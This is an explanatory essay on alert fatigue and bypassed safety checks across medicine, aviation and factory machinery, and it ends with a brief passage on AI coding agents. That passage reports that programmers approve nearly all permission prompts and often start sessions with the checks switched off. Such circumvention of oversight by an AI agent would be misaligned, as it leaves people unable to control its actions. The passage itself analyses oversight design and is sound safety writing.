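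The doctor typed 160, meaning one 160-milligram tablet, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, 38.6 kilograms, and turned the order into 38½ tablets. A dose warning appeared, and the doctor clicked past it.

At UCSF, a pharmacist had to approve each doctor's order before it went to a nurse, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book. The pharmacist on duty also saw a dose warning and approved the order despite it. A dispensing robot then packed the tablets without any further check by a pharmacist, according to Wachter's account as quoted by Rough Type.

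The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was the first person to see how many tablets there were. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the first packet, the screen confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. Hours later he had a major seizure, from which he recovered.

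Alert fatigue explains only the first half of this, in which the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed a correct warning of the kind they dismissed all day. In the second half, Levitt had a well-founded doubt, but the barcode scan reassured her. The scan only checks that the tablets match the order, so it could not detect that the order itself was wrong. The robot relied on the same order, and after the pharmacist's approval, every automated check used the wrong dose as its reference.

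KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) summarises the hospital's own analysis, which found several contributing causes besides alert fatigue. The ordering software was too complex, the pharmacy was overloaded and full of distractions, Levitt was working on an unfamiliar floor, and the hospital's culture may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. As in Tempe, each layer of protection seemed adequate to people who assumed the others were working.

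### A near-hard stop for warfarin

If doctors click past important warnings, hospitals can make those warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested this with a warning about the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which he called one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter".

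A hard stop blocks an order unless someone else gives permission. Strom tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either this block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Penn Medicine reports that the ethics board at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be wrong.

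The block changed prescribing. Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%). At the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped roughly 85 more.

The board ended the trial early, after six months. Four patients in the block group had gone without a drug they needed, two without warfarin and two without the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients was harmed.

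The trial can't show whether the 85 extra dropped orders justified the four delays. The researchers counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether the dropped order was dangerous or necessary. Nobody established how many bleeds the block had prevented. Taking the two drugs together is dangerous, but so is a blood clot in a patient who should be on warfarin, or an untreated infection in someone with HIV. Some 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

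The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. A block seems best suited to orders that are almost never right, such as 39 tablets of Septra in a single dose. For orders that are usually wrong but occasionally vital, someone has to be able to release the drug quickly.

### Ranking, rerouting and filtering warnings

A gentler approach is to rank warnings by severity. The most dangerous drug pairs block the order, the middle group produces a pop-up, and minor ones appear as a line of text that needs no click. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same interaction rules, one with tiers and one without. Doctors accepted 29% of warnings at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the tiered hospital made those warnings hard stops. The middle group is therefore the fairer comparison,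 and acceptance there was also 29% against 10%. Other differences between the two hospitals may have contributed to the gap.

Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and found no clear advantage for tiered warnings. Making doctors type a reason for overriding a warning didn't help either. Acceptance seemed to rise only when some warnings went to a pharmacist, who could discard the irrelevant ones and raise the rest with the doctor. In the studies based on chart review, doctors accepted 39% of the advice delivered in interrupting pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven interventions used those other ways, and four of them went through pharmacists, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

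In a recent hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, doctors revised 41% of the prescriptions flagged by software (50,418 of 123,914) but accepted 73% of pharmacists' objections (160 of 220). Pharmacists presumably objected only to the worst cases, which would explain part of the gap. A pop-up is also easier to ignore than a colleague on the phone.

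Pharmacists did badly in Strom's trial, where clinicians in the control group dropped only 13.5% of orders. The ten-minute limit may have been unfair to the pharmacists, since they could easily call later than that. But rerouting warnings to pharmacists also moves the burden without necessarily reducing it. The pharmacist in San Francisco was the kind of expert filter that Hussain and colleagues recommend, and was dismissing warnings too.

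The remaining option is to remove the rules that produce bad warnings. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant interaction rules, which means the share of warnings they acted on doubled from 7% to 14%. Many hospitals hesitate to delete rules, partly because they fear being sued over a warning that no longer appears.

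Machine learning can help find alert rules to change. Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on nearly three million alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee to predict which ones staff would accept, then looked at what the predictions depended on. They found 96 useful suggestions for changing the rules, which would have eliminated 9.3% of the alerts. People reviewed each suggestion, so the software did not silence any alerts by itself.

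That review is important because the models learn from what staff did, which isn't always what they should have done. A model trained on the clinicians in Nanji's study would learn that they override 78% of kidney warnings and might recommend hiding those warnings, although reviewers thought most of the overrides were mistakes. A safer filter would learn from what happened to patients, but serious harm is rare and takes longer to show up than an override. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, finds that tiers, mandatory reasons and learned filters have each proved feasible at single hospitals. There is less evidence about how they affect patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

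### Alarms at the bedside

A drug warning appears to someone who is about to act and can usually judge it without leaving the desk. A bedside monitor tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and its alarm sounds when a measurement goes outside its limits or the software detects a dangerous rhythm. The alarm alerts whoever is nearby, and checking it means leaving other work to look at the patient.

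For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 adult intensive care beds at UCSF for 31 days in March 2013, four months before the Septra overdose in the children's hospital. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those two beds alone.

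Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances, often by comparing signals. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the blood pressure trace still showed a regular pulse, the alarm was false. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. Even a patient brushing their teeth could set off a false alarm.

Many of the true alarms were also of little use. In one month, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, but 93% ended before they needed treatment, leaving only about a dozen that required a nurse to act.

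The 88.8% applies only to one make of monitor and to alarms for the six rhythm disturbances, which are a small share of all alarms. The nurse scientists also judged only the alarms that occurred, so the study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. But the result is similar to those from other hospitals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites earlier estimates of 86% to 99.5%.

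Some of these false alarms were avoidable without missing more emergencies. The five electrodes on a patient's torso give seven views of the heartbeat, and in some views the signal may be too weak for the software to count the beats. Drew and colleagues recommend that the software use all seven, so that a weak signal in one no longer looks like a stopped heart. UCSF's settings also added to the alarms. The hospital had toned down some of the manufacturer's loudest alarms, but it had given a sound to several that the manufacturer had left silent, including those for breathing rate and for irregular rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart. A patient whose upper chambers always beat irregularly could set off the same alarm again and again, when the staff needed to hear it only once.

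### A death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010 a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. His monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before his heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The Boston Globe reported that someone had also turned off the monitor's separate crisis alarm, which was designed to be impossible to overlook.

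Whoever turned off the louder alarm left the quieter ones on, and may have thought they were enough. They might have been on a calm ward, but the nurses on this unit had grown used to the sound and stopped noticing it. An inspection of the equipment could have found that the louder alarm was off, but not that nurses were missing the quieter ones, which had sounded as designed.

The death helped make alarms a national issue, and in 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm safety one of its national goals. The problem has since spread beyond intensive care, along with monitoring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers sensors that patients wear on ordinary wards. Of the 48 studies that looked at the sensors' alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, and some hospitals had deliberately disabled the alarms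 because earlier alarms had exhausted the nurses.

### Fewer alarms at Boston Medical Center

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot at another Boston hospital, Boston Medical Center, that removed unneeded alarms from one heart ward. Many of the ward's alarms warned that a patient's heart rate was slightly too high or too low. They beeped briefly and stopped by themselves when the rate recovered, so nurses had learned to wait them out.

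The team widened the heart-rate limits so small deviations no longer set off an alarm. It also raised the remaining heart-rate alarms to the crisis level, which sounds until a nurse responds. The ward's average number of audible alarms per week fell 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967. The hospital reported no harm from missed alarms.

The two changes depend on each other. An alarm that won't stop by itself would be unbearable at the old rate of one every seven seconds across the ward. At one a minute, nurses can answer each one, and they have more reason to, because an alarm now means a patient has gone well outside the normal range. But the same alarm limits would not suit every patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which training nurses to set alarms for the individual patient reduced false alarms and fatigue, but notes that nurses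 often leave the default settings unchanged.

The pilot gives strong evidence that alarm noise fell, but much weaker evidence that patients stayed as safe as before. The new settings were bound to reduce the number of alarms, so the 89% drop confirms that the change took effect. Safety is harder to establish because deaths from missed alarms are rare. A ward that averaged one such death a year would have about a 90% chance of seeing none in any given six weeks. The hospital also compared the ward only with its own past, and staff may have been unusually attentive during the pilot because they knew that alarms were under scrutiny. A proper test of safety would have needed many wards, some keeping the old settings, and a record of how quickly nurses reached the patients who were really in danger.

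## Terrain warnings in small aircraft

In Alaska, terrain warnings sounded in small aircraft at heights where pilots could legally fly. Unlike the heart ward in Boston, which could widen its alarm limits to suit its patients, the pilots could only use a switch that silenced every terrain alert, and those at some companies did so routinely.

### Checking the flight path against a map

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into ground they haven't seen, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. A terrain awareness and warning system is meant to prevent this. It uses GPS position and altitude to project the aircraft's flight path, then compares the path with a stored map of ground heights. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018) describes a typical unit, made by Honeywell. A voice says "caution terrain" when the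 aircraft is about a minute from dangerous ground and "pull up" at about 30 seconds. The warnings repeat until the aircraft is clear.

The system also needs a rule for how much clearance is enough. American law requires Class B equipment in commuter and charter turbine aeroplanes with six to nine passenger seats. At the time of the two accidents described below, the standard for Class B set the clearance at 700 feet in cruise and 500 feet in descent. A pilot cruising at 600 feet, well away from any airport, would get alerts even over flat ground.

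The inhibit switch on the Honeywell unit turns off all the spoken warnings and warning lamps. It stays on until somebody presses it again, and a white lamp is lit while it is on. Honeywell intended it mainly for landings at airports missing from the database, such as private strips, and for good-weather landings at some airports close to high ground. In its guide, Honeywell told pilots not to use the switch in normal operations.

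### Why the warning suits airlines

Airliners normally fly under instrument rules, which require them to stay at least 1,000 feet above obstacles along the route when away from airports, or 2,000 feet in mountains. They also land at airports that are in the warning system's database. An alert in cruise therefore usually means something has gone wrong, and the crew has good reason to act on it.

NBAA, the American trade association for business aviation, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in these accidents among airlines over two decades. *SE001*, a report on the introduction of the equipment, puts the safety benefit in US commercial aviation at more than 95%. Navigation and training also improved over the same years, so the warnings probably don't account for the whole fall, but it is large enough that they could have prevented many accidents even if they account for only part of it.

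Pilots still have to respond to alerts. NBAA cites 38 turbine aeroplane accidents in business aviation between 2017 and 2025, which killed 114 people. The head of its working group says pilots' response rates to alerts are "generally quite poor".

### Legal flying at 500 feet

The rules for small commercial aeroplanes let pilots fly by sight as low as 500 feet above the ground in daylight. A pilot between 500 and 700 feet was therefore flying legally but below the warning threshold. According to Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts*, the warning system was originally designed for instrument flight, and there is no agreed way to use it when flying low by sight.

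A pilot flying by sight avoids a hillside by looking at it. The terrain warning computer has no data on what the pilot can see, so it gives the same alert whether the hillside is visible or hidden in cloud. In clear air the alert is a nuisance alarm, and over low ground it can go on for the whole cruise.

Pilots in Alaska often have to fly this low. The chief pilot of Hageland Aviation, a commuter airline, told the NTSB that cloud frequently kept flights between 500 and 700 feet. More than two-thirds of the company's destinations lacked the weather reporting or communications needed for instrument flight. She opposed raising the company's minimum height to stop the alerts, because she considered 500 feet safe and hundreds of other operators had the same minimum. The board pointed out that Hageland couldn't change the alert threshold but could choose how low its pilots flew. Both had a point,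 since flying 200 feet higher would be little trouble on a clear day but could mean cancelling the flight under a low ceiling.

### The sightseeing flight near Ketchikan

On 25 June 2015 a floatplane operated by Promech Air hit a mountain about 24 miles from Ketchikan, killing the pilot and eight cruise-ship passengers. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3, N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017) describes rain, mist and cloud low enough to hide the higher ridges. At least two other tour companies had decided not to fly, and Promech took some passengers from one of them.

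The pilot had been flying tours there for less than two months. He took off from Rudyerd Bay at 12:07, and his passengers had to be back on their ship by 12:30. He could have taken a 25-minute route over land or a 30-minute route mostly over water, where he could have flown lower, beneath the cloud. He chose the land route, which passes two similar mountains before turning west. He turned after the first, possibly mistaking it for the second, and flew towards a 1,900-foot mountain that was probably hidden in cloud. He pulled up hard about two seconds before impact.

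The recorded data, the wreckage and a passenger's photograph show the terrain warning switch set to "inhibit". Promech's pilots told investigators that flying near terrain and landing on water set off frequent nuisance alerts, which they sometimes silenced. It is unclear whether the accident pilot had silenced the alerts himself or had failed to check that they were on.

The recorded altitudes give a rough estimate of how much warning he missed. Over the lake he was about 1,050 feet above the surface, well above the alert threshold. He then crossed a 900-foot ridge at about 1,500 feet, which left 600 feet of clearance, and flew nearly level for another 30 seconds before he hit the mountain. The alerts would probably have started by the time he crossed the ridge. Clearing the summit would have required climbing about 400 feet in those 30 seconds, a rate of 800 feet per minute. He could also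 have turned back.

He would also have had to believe the warning. On his previous tour that morning, he had flown as low as 375 feet above the ground. If the alerts had been on, he would presumably have heard them then too, and still landed safely.

The NTSB gave as probable causes the pilot's decision to keep flying by sight into cloud, where he lost track of his position, and a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather. Promech's president had flown a tour that day in weather below the legal minimum. The board also blamed the lack of a formal safety programme and weak control over which flights could leave. It found that nuisance alerts, and pilots' use of the switch to stop them, kept the warning system from protecting low-flying aircraft, but it did not list the silenced alerts as a cause.

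### Hageland flight 3153

On 2 October 2016 a Hageland Cessna left the village of Quinhagak at 11:33 for Togiak, with two pilots and one passenger. The company's operations agent had suggested flying by instruments, but the captain preferred to fly by sight, and the weather reported at both airports allowed it. The crew cruised 500 to 700 feet above the ground.

A second Hageland crew, two minutes behind, met unexpected fog and turned south over lower ground. The same detour would have added less than five minutes to the first crew's flight, but they continued towards the mountains, climbed, and probably entered cloud. At 11:57 their aircraft struck a ridge at about 2,300 feet, and all three people on board died.

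Honeywell simulated the alerts for an estimated flight path. With the alerts on, the crew would have heard "pull up" for most of the flight. As they approached the ridge, they would have heard "caution terrain" 46 seconds before impact and "pull up" from 36 seconds before. The NTSB judged this enough time to escape. The exact timing is uncertain because nobody knows when the aircraft climbed during its last four minutes, and Honeywell had to assume it flew level for the final three nautical miles.

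The evidence about the switch is weaker than in the Ketchikan case. The crash destroyed the memory chip that would have recorded its setting. Scans of the wreckage showed the switch in the position that leaves the alerts on, but the impact could have moved it. The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably silenced the alerts for most or all of the flight, since Hageland's pilots did so routinely and the second crew had done so that morning. That seems the most likely explanation. But if the alerts were on, the crew had been hearing "pull up" for most of the flight and had little reason to treat the last warning differently.

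Hageland had no written policy on using the switch that silenced terrain alerts. Managers said that pilots could silence the alerts only when they could see that they would clear the terrain, but the company didn't tell pilots when to turn the alerts back on. One senior pilot relied on remembering to do so during the descent checklist, which didn't mention it. Another said that if he had silenced the alerts for an airport missing from the database, he would turn them back on after landing. Pilots couldn't practise responding to the alerts because the company's flight simulator didn't have them, so the instructor had to say when one had gone off.

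The probable cause was the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to climb or turn away as soon as they lost sight of the ground. This time the NTSB named Hageland's routine use of the switch as a contributing cause, along with inadequate guidance on turning the alerts back on. It also blamed the company's training and the regulator's oversight of it.

### How "off" became the normal setting

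Another Hageland Cessna had crashed at Saint Mary's, Alaska, in 2013. Its terrain unit had operated for 12,206 hours, and according to the NTSB the alerts had been inhibited for 9,277 of them, or 76%, although the inhibit switch was intended for unusual landings.

The terrain alert repeats until the aircraft has enough clearance, but a pilot under a low cloud ceiling can't climb, so the switch is the only way to stop the noise. The pilot has this reason to keep the alerts off for as long as the aircraft cruises low, which may be most of the flight. Turning them back on restarts the noise at once, and leaving them off usually has no visible consequence.

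The next pilot may then take over an aircraft with the alerts already off, which one Hageland pilot thought had happened to her. Honeywell recommended testing the system, including checking the switch, before every flight, but Hageland required the test only before the first flight of the day. The white lamp was supposed to remind pilots, and Hageland's chief pilot called it very difficult to ignore, but the NTSB warned that pilots who used the switch often might stop noticing it.

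Silencing the alerts is reasonable while the pilot can see the ground. Leaving them off becomes dangerous when visibility gets worse, perhaps gradually, and the pilot is too busy to think about a switch pressed 20 minutes earlier. The NTSB noted that in this and similar accidents, crews hit terrain after flying into poor visibility with the alerts still off.

Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* lists two more Alaska accidents with the alerts inhibited, at Aleknagik in 2010 and Juneau in 2015. Together with Saint Mary's, Ketchikan and probably Togiak, that makes five. That count is only weak evidence that the silence caused the crashes. If pilots generally had the alerts off 76% of the time, there would be about a one in four chance that five randomly chosen flights all had them off (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). The timing of the alerts in each accident is better evidence that they could have helped.

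### What the board asked for and what changed

After Ketchikan, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to find ways to reduce nuisance alerts without losing the protection in single-engine commercial aircraft that often fly below the threshold. It repeated the request after Togiak, and also asked the FAA to help operators write procedures for testing, silencing and restoring the alerts, and to change the equipment standard so that silenced alerts can't stay off indefinitely. Hageland added a step to its approach and landing checklist to turn the alerts back on.

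An FAA standard that took effect in August 2017 lowered the Class B cruise threshold to 500 feet, but only for new models of the equipment. Aircraft with older units kept the 700-foot threshold. Even with a new unit, a small rise in the ground could set off an alert for a pilot flying at the legal minimum of 500 feet.

RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation equipment, gives a threshold of 200 feet for Class C systems, intended for smaller aircraft (RTCA, 2020). A pilot at 500 feet would be 300 feet above that threshold, though a lower threshold can also mean a later warning over rising ground. At a meeting in May 2019, RTCA's committee noted that use of the inhibit switch was a common theme in these accidents, which were not limited to Alaska.

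If alerts came back on automatically, as European speed warnings do each time a car starts, pilots wouldn't have to remember the switch. But it's hard to choose how long the alerts should stay off, and the NTSB didn't specify a time limit. If the Togiak crew had last pressed the switch at 11:50, a ten-minute limit would have restored the alerts at 12:00, three minutes after the crash. A five-minute limit would have restored them at 11:55, in time for the final warnings, but the crew would have had to press the switch about four times during 20 minutes of low flying, which pilots might well come to do without thinking.

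The FAA's 2023 notice *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts* warns that routine use of the switch can cause distraction and complacency. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that the notice recommends operators review their training on the switch. But the notice creates no new legal requirement, and Vertical points out that it offers no model procedures. Operators still have to decide for themselves when a pilot flying low by sight should silence the alerts. In aircraft with older units, pilots still have to remember to turn the alerts back on.

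## Bypassed guards on factory machines

German safety specialists estimated in 2004 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices in metalworking firms. Pilots in Alaska silenced terrain warnings that were usually of no use to them, but machine guards hardly ever give false alarms. Most of the metalworkers bypassed guards because they slowed the work or made part of it impossible, not because they were inaccurate.

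### How an interlocked guard works

A press or lathe can crush a hand, so its maker puts the moving parts behind a gate fitted with a switch. *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard ISO 14119, sets out what such an interlocking guard must do. The dangerous parts can't run until the gate is closed, and opening it while they are running sends the machine a command to stop. Some gates also stay locked until the parts have stopped.

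A switch can detect an open gate far more reliably than a camera can tell whether a driver meant to leave the lane. But an open gate doesn't always mean danger. The machine stops even if a fitter has only opened the gate to look at a tool from a metre away. A driver can ignore a needless beep, but a fitter who needs to see the machine moving must either do without the view or bypass the guard.

### The German survey

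The federation of German industrial accident insurers, then called the HVBG, published the first detailed study of the problem. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires. The first drew 940 replies from people at training centres and in the insurers' inspection services, about two-thirds of them insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were bypassed permanently or some of the time. They attributed just under a quarter of accidents at work to bypassing, and thought that about a third of firms tolerated it.

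These figures are opinions, and the one about accidents is especially uncertain because the insurers' statistics had no code for bypassed guards. The insurers recorded about 677,000 accidents at machines between 1996 and 2000. In 62,080 of these, or 9%, the operator had reached into the machine or come too close. Bypassing may also have caused other accidents, such as those in which a machine caught someone who was standing still, so the true share could be higher than 9%. But the statistics don't confirm the estimate of a quarter. The safety manager of Audi's Neckarsulm plant told the researchers that such high rates of bypassing didn't match his experience, though a large carmaker is not a typical metalworking firm.

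For the second questionnaire, inspectors on routine visits recorded details whenever they found a bypassed device or an employee told them about one. Their reports covered 202 machines, 58% of them built in 1995 or later, so old equipment doesn't explain the problem. These machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though bypassing didn't necessarily cause all of them.

### What workers gain

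When the first group gave reasons for bypassing in their own words, 43% of the answers were about time: working faster, pressure to perform, or higher output. These were about four times as common as answers that blamed ignorance or misjudgment of the danger. About a quarter of the operators of the 202 machines said that bypassing sped up the work or raised output, and a similar share said it let them watch the process. In about 9% of cases, the work couldn't be done without bypassing.

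On many of the machines, workers had no safe way to do the job. They had bypassed guards on 82 machines for tasks outside normal production, such as setting up, and 63 of those machines had no safe arrangement for the task. During automatic production, when nobody should need to reach in often, workers had bypassed guards on 100 of the 202 machines, probably including some of the same ones. Sixty of the 100 had no safe arrangement for when somebody had to reach in.

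In 69% of cases, a guard that someone had bypassed for a particular job was still bypassed when automatic production resumed, although restoring it was nearly always quick. Terrain alerts similarly stayed off after the landing.

On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger of bypassing guards at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues think operators come to believe that bypassing is harmless because on most days nothing happens. The operators may have known their own machines better than a visiting inspector did, but they could easily work a thousand shifts without seeing an accident that happens once in ten thousand.

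### What managers knew

Production pressure also came from the firm. Among the operators, 83% thought the bypass benefited the company. Just under 60% of those questioned about the 202 machines said the firm tolerated bypassing, and 14% said the firm expected it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard. In more than half the cases, nobody had considered the operators' wishes when buying the machine.

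The insurers' federation has since become the DGUV, and its research institute ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022. The DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety professionals.

| | 2004 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| Measure | Share of devices bypassed | Share of machines with a bypassed device |
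| Estimate | 37% | 27%; 40% in wood and metal |
| Management | A third of firms tolerate it | 51% knew of a case that a superior was aware of |

The first and last estimates, 37% and 27%, don't show that bypassing fell, because the surveys measured different things in different industries. The closest match for the earlier figure is the 40% for wood and metal, which suggests no improvement. But the earlier figure is a share of guards, not machines, and a machine with several guards counts as bypassed if any one of them is. If every machine had three guards and workers bypassed 15% of guards at random, about 39% of machines would have at least one bypassed guard. The share of guards bypassed in metalworking could therefore have fallen by half without showing up in the new figure. Most respondents (57%) believed bypassing had become less common over the previous decade, while 19% thought it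 had increased.

The newer survey also links bypassing to management's tolerance of it. Respondents in firms where superiors tolerated bypassing estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% in other firms. Accidents caused by bypassing had occurred in 37% of the tolerant firms and 18% of the others. Tolerance probably encourages bypassing, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines can't meet their targets with the guards working.

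### Removing the gain first

ISO 14119 starts with the reason people tamper with safeguards, whereas the usual response is a stronger lock. A 2007 amendment to the standard's first edition already advised designers to remove the foreseeable reason for defeating a switch, for instance by providing special operating modes for particular tasks (ISO, 2007). The 2013 edition turned this advice into a four-step procedure, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide by the interlock maker Fortress Safety.

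The designer first follows the basic rules for choosing and fitting the interlock, then assesses whether anyone would have a motive to defeat it. If so, the designer removes or reduces the motive by changing the design or adding an operating mode, then adds extra protection against tampering if any motive remains. *Stop manipulation*, a guide by Pilz, another supplier, includes a version of the assessment table. The table distinguishes automatic production, setting up, test runs, process monitoring and servicing, and scores what a worker would gain without the protective device as 0 (nothing), + (a minor benefit) or ++ (a substantial one).

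Suppose a packaging machine jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift. Opening the guard gate stops the machine. The worker frees the carton, closes the gate and restarts the machine, but the next carton sticks too. Clearing each jam takes three attempts, or four and a half minutes in total. With the guard bypassed, the worker can watch the cartons move and clear the jam in one minute, at the risk of losing a finger. Bypassing the guard saves 42 minutes a shift, nearly 9% of the working day.

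Now suppose the designer adds a slow-speed mode. With the gate open, the machine moves slowly, only while the worker holds down an enabling switch, and stops when they let go. Clearing a jam this way takes 75 seconds, so bypassing the guard would save only three more minutes a shift.

| Gain from bypassing | Open gate always stops the machine | Slow-speed mode available |
|---|---|---|
| Time | ++ (42 minutes a shift) | + (3 minutes a shift) |
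| View of the moving cartons | ++ | 0 |
| Fewer restarts | ++ | 0 |

The slow mode is less safe than a complete stop while someone is clearing a jam, but it makes the guard more likely to be working for the rest of the shift. Cutting the power is the simplest protection, but DGUV's *Safe drive controls with frequency converters* (2014) notes that this is often impossible when someone has to clear a fault with the machine running. The designer could also reduce the number of jams. Going from 12 to two a shift would cut the time saved by bypassing the guard to seven minutes, even without a new mode.

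### When the safe mode is too slow

A special mode removes the motive for bypassing a guard only if people can do the job in it. Apfeld and colleagues describe computer-controlled lathes that had a setting-up mode for use with the door open. European standards limited the spindle to 50 revolutions per minute in that mode, but finding the exact starting point on a workpiece required about 1,000, or the tool might break. Smoothing the metal with emery cloth required more than 1,000, and it took both hands, so the operator couldn't hold an enabling switch. A designer who checked only that the machine had a setting-up mode would have missed these problems, so the assessment has to cover each task.

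An operating mode can also allow too much and become an approved way to bypass safeguards. Some machines have a process-observation mode, which lets them run with most of their safeguards off. It is allowed only where the work can't be done any other way, but Apfeld and colleagues found that firms often misused it. They warned that without discipline it quickly becomes the only mode anyone uses.

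Sometimes a much smaller change is enough. In a comment printed with the 2006 study, the switch makers Elan and Schmersal describe a gate that stays locked for a fixed time after each cycle, so the operator loses valuable seconds. A sensor that detects when the moving parts have stopped can release the gate sooner without reducing protection.

### Evidence that it works

Providing a safe arrangement for special tasks could plausibly reduce bypassing, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Of the 82 machines bypassed for special tasks, 63 had no such arrangement. This seems to support the approach, but the inspectors recorded only bypassed machines. If 77% of all machines lacked a safe arrangement, the same result would appear even if having one made no difference. Workers bypassed the guards on the other 19 machines despite having a safe arrangement, often because the guard blocked their view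 or slowed them down.

According to DGUV, 45% of respondents in the newer survey said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as gates. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise don't obstruct the work. This fits the idea that people leave a safeguard alone if it doesn't hinder them. But light barriers may also be harder to bypass, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

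A convincing test would add a usable slow-speed mode to some machines in a factory and not to others, then check the guards on both groups of machines without warning. The German surveys can't replace this test because standards, machines and training all changed between surveys.

### Cost and physical protection

A slow-speed mode needs suitable controls and a drive that can reliably limit its speed, and adding these later is expensive. For one milling machine in the 2006 study, Apfeld and colleagues concluded that the firm should have specified a suitable mode when it ordered the machine. Small firms are the least likely to take bypassing into account when they buy machines. In the newer survey, 34% of respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees said their firm did so, compared with 65% from large firms.

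The time saved can pay for some of the equipment. In the packaging example, the slow mode saves 39 minutes a shift compared with stopping the machine for every jam. If an hour of production is worth €60, that comes to €39 a shift, or about €8,600 over 220 shifts. A firm whose workers already bypass the guard would not gain this money, because it already gets the extra output at their risk.

Machines need physical protection against tampering where workers would still gain something by bypassing a guard, as with the last three minutes in the example, or where a moment's contact could kill. Designers can use coded switches, fastenings that are hard to reach or remove, and controls that check whether the gate's signals make sense. A light barrier can't always replace a solid guard, because the guard may also have to stop flying metal.

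Stronger locks do little good on a machine that people can't run with its guards working. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, recalls at least two occasions when he had to review machinery that protective devices had made unusable. Euchner, which sells safety switches and would profit from demand for stronger ones, said in its comment on the 2006 study that trying to make a completely tamper-proof switch was hopeless. Punishment seems to have limits too. SHP, a British trade magazine, reports anecdotal evidence from the country's safety regulator that some operators keep defeating interlocks even after enforcement action.

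### The EU rules from 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive in January 2027. It keeps manufacturers' existing duties to allow for foreseeable misuse and make guards hard to bypass. The main addition on bypassing is that manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must keep evidence of any intervention in it. Only four of the 126 bypassing methods recorded in the 2006 study involved software, but an inspector can spot a tampered switch far more easily than a changed line of code. The regulation covers only machines that come onto the market after it takes effect, so existing machines with no safe way to clear a jam can stay in use for years.

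## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Programmers approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. A quarter of its interactive sessions start with the checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a machine guard, a permission prompt halts the work, so the people it protects save time by removing it. But a prompt only works if someone reads it and makes the right decision, whereas a closed guard keeps a hand away from the blade even when the operator is daydreaming.

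### What the agent does and when it asks

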